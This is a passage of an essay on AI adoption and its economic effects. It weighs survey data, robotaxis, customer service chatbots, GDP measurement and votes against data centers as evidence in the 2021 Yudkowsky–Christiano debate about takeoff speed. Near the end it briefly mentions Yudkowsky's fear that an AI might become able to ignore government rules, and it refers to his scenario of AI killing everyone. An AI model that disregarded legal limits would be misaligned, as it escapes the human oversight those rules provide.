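| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Businesses that use AI in any function | 18% |
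| Census Bureau, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same | 32% |
| Workers | November 2025 | People who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Executives, weighted by employees | November 2025 | Firms that use language models | 54% |
| Executives, weighted by employees | November 2025 | Firms that use any AI | 78% |

Weighting matters because large firms use AI more and employ most people. Suppose nine shops with five employees each don't use AI, and one company with 455 employees does. Then 10% of businesses use AI, but they employ 91% of workers. Allen thinks differences in whom the surveys count are probably the biggest reason for the gap between 18% and 78%. I doubt this, since weighting by employees raises the Census figure only to 32%. Executives may count much lighter use as adoption. The Census figures have a weakness too, because only about 10% of the businesses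 contacted for the detailed AI questions replied.

Payment records can also mislead. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but the figure comes from Ramp, a business payments company, and covers only businesses in Ramp's data (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The Census figure for all American businesses was less than half as high.

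Most use is also light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 12% of the workers in Allen's comparison used generative AI every day. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of the businesses using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

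### Shulman's list of open industries

When Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that regulation would block most of AI's economic benefits, Shulman used the official breakdown of American output to list industries that could still benefit. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories, so the limit was which tasks robots could do cheaply enough. Warehouses and logistics were worth hundreds of billions, restaurants, grocers and hotels around a trillion, finance over a trillion, and software close to half a trillion. Even in medicine and law, he said, a licensed professional could simply relay a machine's advice and so serve more people.

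Yudkowsky called these "cheerfully optimistic ingredients" and complained that they left out how much would go wrong. He pointed out that nobody had built a fenced-off city for cars that could nearly drive themselves. Shulman replied that past growth had happened despite a normal amount of failure and stupidity, and that AI would still have a very large effect if it was handled as badly as earlier technologies.

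The Census data allow a rough check. Most figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The health care figure is from Kent Applied, and the manufacturing figure is calculated from the changes Allen reports.

| Industry | Legal position, according to Shulman | Businesses using AI | All businesses at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
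| Information, including software | Software development almost wholly unregulated | 39.7% (May 2026) | 19.8% |
| Finance and insurance | Room for AI in sales and management | 33.9% (May 2026) | 19.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | Highly regulated and licensed | 27.6% (October 2026) | 24.6% |
| Retail | Mostly permitted | About 14% (May 2026) | 19.8% |
| Manufacturing | Robotic factories permitted | About 12% (late 2025) | 18% |

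Health care and finance use AI more than average, and retail and manufacturing use it less. We would expect the opposite if regulation were the main obstacle. Businesses use AI most where people work with text and numbers, and least where they handle objects. Construction, transportation and agriculture also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

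Shulman was right that the law leaves a lot of room for AI, even in medicine. But most of the money on his list was in physical industries, where the real limit, as he said, is that robots still can't do enough of the work cheaply.

A business also counts as a user if one employee has AI draft a letter, so adoption is a poor measure of how much AI changes. In medicine, the law matters most when AI produces something that needs approval. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in the final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. An AI that could design such a drug in an hour would hardly shorten that wait, and Yudkowsky made the same point about vaccines. But even without a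 regulator, doctors would need some of that time to see whether patients got better.

### Robotaxis, building and customer service

Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to explain what he meant by friction. He imagined that the company about to end the world could also build a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved it. In late 2021 he guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product.

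He was wrong if robotaxis count. Waymo has offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020, and by April 2025 it was selling 250,000 rides a week across several cities. He may have meant cars that can drive anywhere, which nobody sells yet.

Legal barriers explain only part of the slow spread of robotaxis. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from banning them, but Waymo didn't begin paid service in Austin until 2025. For most of those eight years, the obstacle was making the cars safe and cheap enough. In New York, the law still required a driver in 2025, so even a company with a perfectly safe car couldn't have sold driverless rides.

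Construction fits Yudkowsky's argument better. Shulman accepted that the law limits what people can build, but expected large profits from doing the permitted building more efficiently. There is little sign of those profits so far. Planning rules can't be the whole reason, because builders are free to use better tools on the houses they have permission to build. Another limit is that today's AI can't do physical work such as roofing, although it can write bids for those jobs.

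Hardly any law prevents companies from automating customer service. Yudkowsky thought companies might well replace their already outsourced support lines with even worse chatbots. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. The next year its chief executive said the company had cut costs at the expense of quality, and it began recruiting people again, though no regulator had intervened. The assistant could handle many simple requests, but customers still wanted people for some other requests.

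### Output and productivity since ChatGPT

The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by between 3% and 3.5% in each year from 2023 to 2025. Its method gives fast-growing poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates would, which makes these figures slightly higher. US output grew by nearly 3% in 2023 and 2024 and by a little over 2% in 2025. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, or grow by about 19% a year, and growth has not begun to approach that rate.

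American labor productivity, or output per hour, grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This could be an early effect of AI, but the recent figures are well within the normal range, since growth has averaged about 2% a year since the late 1940s.

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Even if they are right, the productivity gain might not be visible in national statistics, because 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

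The Census Bureau also asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok writes that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when about 5% of businesses used AI.

AI clearly affects national output only through data center construction. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of output. The 92% figure exaggerates AI's contribution, partly because the category includes ordinary computers and partly because some of the equipment is imported. When a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and then subtract $100 for the import, so American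 output doesn't change. Installing the server and constructing the building do add to American output.

Apart from this construction, I don't think anyone can yet point to a clear effect of AI on national output.

### Why total output moves slowly

GDP can grow smoothly even when a technology is revolutionary. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth notes that official US GDP, adjusted for inflation, has grown only about sixfold since 1960. He thinks any of several things on his desk, such as his smartphone, would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

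He says this is because statisticians usually value past and present production at recent prices. In his example, an economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, because brass is now so cheap that making more of it adds little to the total.

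Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He once thought GDP's smooth growth was strong evidence against a sudden takeoff, but now thinks it is almost no evidence, because GDP could still look smooth after a large jump in AI.

In the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, one reader objected that official American figures don't use a single year's prices. The government instead uses chain-weighting, which in effect updates the prices every year. For each pair of years, it takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones. For the first year of cheap brass, this gives

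√(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02,

so official output would double. The objection is a good one, and it means that a sudden revolution in a large industry should show up when it happens. But the effect fades if the same thing keeps happening. Suppose that every year the price of brass falls tenfold again and people buy five times as much, while nothing changes for apples.

| Year | Units of brass | Price of brass | Share of spending on brass | Growth in measured output |
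|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 15 | 10 cents | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 1 cent | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | 0.1 cents | 11% | 41% |

Brass production improves at the same rate every year but adds less and less to growth, because people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. If they bought 20 times as much brass whenever its price fell tenfold, that share would grow, and each improvement would add more to growth.

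Machine translation has probably behaved like the brass in the table. In 2021 Yudkowsky named "universal translators that finally work", which he had expected since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, as a possible source of a sudden rise in AI's usefulness. Shulman estimated the translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year and thought good automatic translation would create hundreds of billions in value, for instance by making outsourcing easier. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be shocked if many people came to use machine translation, but he would be much more impressed if it helped workers move between countries and raised world output.

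By 2024, AI could translate text for less than a hundredth of a cent a word. A professional translator might charge 10 cents a word, or $100 million for a billion words. At a hundredth of a cent a word, translating a hundred times as much text would cost $10 million, so spending on translation would fall by 90%.

Any large effect of machine translation on output would have to come through trade and work. When eBay introduced automatic translation in 2014, American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by more than 10%, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu. But Yudkowsky's doubts about labor mobility look sound, because a nurse who wants to work abroad needs a visa and a license even if translation removes the language barrier.

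AI as a whole isn't like brass yet, because spending on it is rising quickly. It has little effect on total output mainly because it does so little of the economy's work. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all work ten times as productive, the economy still needs every kind of work in the same proportions, and the people it frees can do the rest. The labor needed for each unit of output falls from 1 to (1 − *s*) + *s*/10, so total output grows by a factor of

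1 / (1 − 0.9*s*).

| Share of work that AI makes ten times as productive | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 1.10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Software was about 2% of American output by Shulman's 2021 figure, so making all of it ten times as productive would add less than 2% to the total, unless better software also improved other industries. To double output, AI would have to make about 56% of all work ten times as productive. Yudkowsky had a similar intuition, telling Cotra that ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much, though he was less sure of this than of other things.

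In this model, the last tenth of the work adds more output than the first nine-tenths. AI could therefore spread through the economy at a steady rate and still have most of its effect near the end. This makes flat output today weak evidence against explosive economic growth later, and a sudden rise in output wouldn't prove that AI's abilities had jumped.

The formula depends on the assumption that people can move to the remaining work. If AI leaves thousands of office workers free to build houses but the law doesn't allow more houses, output will rise less than the formula implies. This part of Yudkowsky's argument about housing holds even if regulators leave most AI alone.

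### Votes against data centers

Friction has recently begun to affect the supply of AI as well as its use. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

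This resembles the opposition to new housing that Yudkowsky liked to cite. But the barriers he described mostly limited what people could do with AI, while developers could keep improving it. A shortage of data centers would slow AI development, because developers need computing power for training and research, and so it would delay his scenario too.

Christiano thought in 2021 that some places would refuse to build what AI needed, but that the whole world probably wouldn't. Shulman likewise expected new factories to go wherever governments welcomed them. Companies can also choose other sites for data centers, and these 41 votes covered a small part of the country. A company that loses a site meant to supply 2% of its computing power is only 2% short until it can build elsewhere. State or national bans would be much harder to get around.

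### Law, reorganization and reliability

AI's small effect on output has at least three causes besides its limited share of work: legal barriers, the time companies need to reorganize, and systems that aren't reliable enough. These causes are easy to confuse because each can leave a business with an impressive tool and no extra output.

Yudkowsky put the most weight on law. Law clearly matters for new drugs, housing and driverless taxis in New York, but it explains little about which businesses use AI. Most businesses don't seem to run into legal obstacles they hadn't foreseen. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. This is only modest evidence, because the businesses using AI may not be the ones that expected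 to, and others may have made no plans because they already knew about the legal obstacles.

Reorganization probably explains more. When factory owners first got electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Two-thirds of the businesses that use AI now do so in a similarly limited way, only to help people with existing tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that businesses using AI in more functions tend to perform better and are more likely to have cut jobs. AI may be the cause, but successful companies can also afford to try it in more places.

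Yudkowsky expected slow reorganization too. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he listed slow adoption and bureaucratic rigidity inside companies alongside regulation. Christiano's view also allows for slow reorganization, since he expected AI's impact to build up over years.

Unreliability best explains the eight-year wait in Austin and Klarna's return to hiring people. It also fits Naam's finding that AI's time horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmarks imply. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2021, when he said that GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like his car that could handle 99% of situations. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 had little value but blamed its stupidity more than its gaps. Both men expected unreliable AI to earn little, so evidence of unreliability hardly separates their views.

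Each possible cause of flat output implies a different future. If companies mostly need time to reorganize, output should accelerate over several years even if AI stops improving. If reliability is the problem, industries could change quickly, but at different times, as AI becomes good enough for each one. If the law is the main barrier, AI could keep improving with little effect on output until governments changed the rules or an AI became able to ignore them, as Yudkowsky feared. The evidence so far points more to reorganization and reliability than to law, which makes Yudkowsky's explanation for flat output look weaker than his prediction of it.

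The prediction still deserves some credit. Ordinary growth in 2026 is unsurprising on either view, because Christiano didn't expect an economic explosion this soon. But ordinary growth alongside AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is more surprising on his view. If his view implied a 40% chance that AI this capable would arrive before output clearly accelerated, and Yudkowsky's implied a 75% chance, the combination would favor Yudkowsky by about 1.9 to one. Neither man stated these figures. The odds both men gave on the Riemann hypothesis cover much of the same evidence, so a tally of their record should count either those odds or this combination, but not both.
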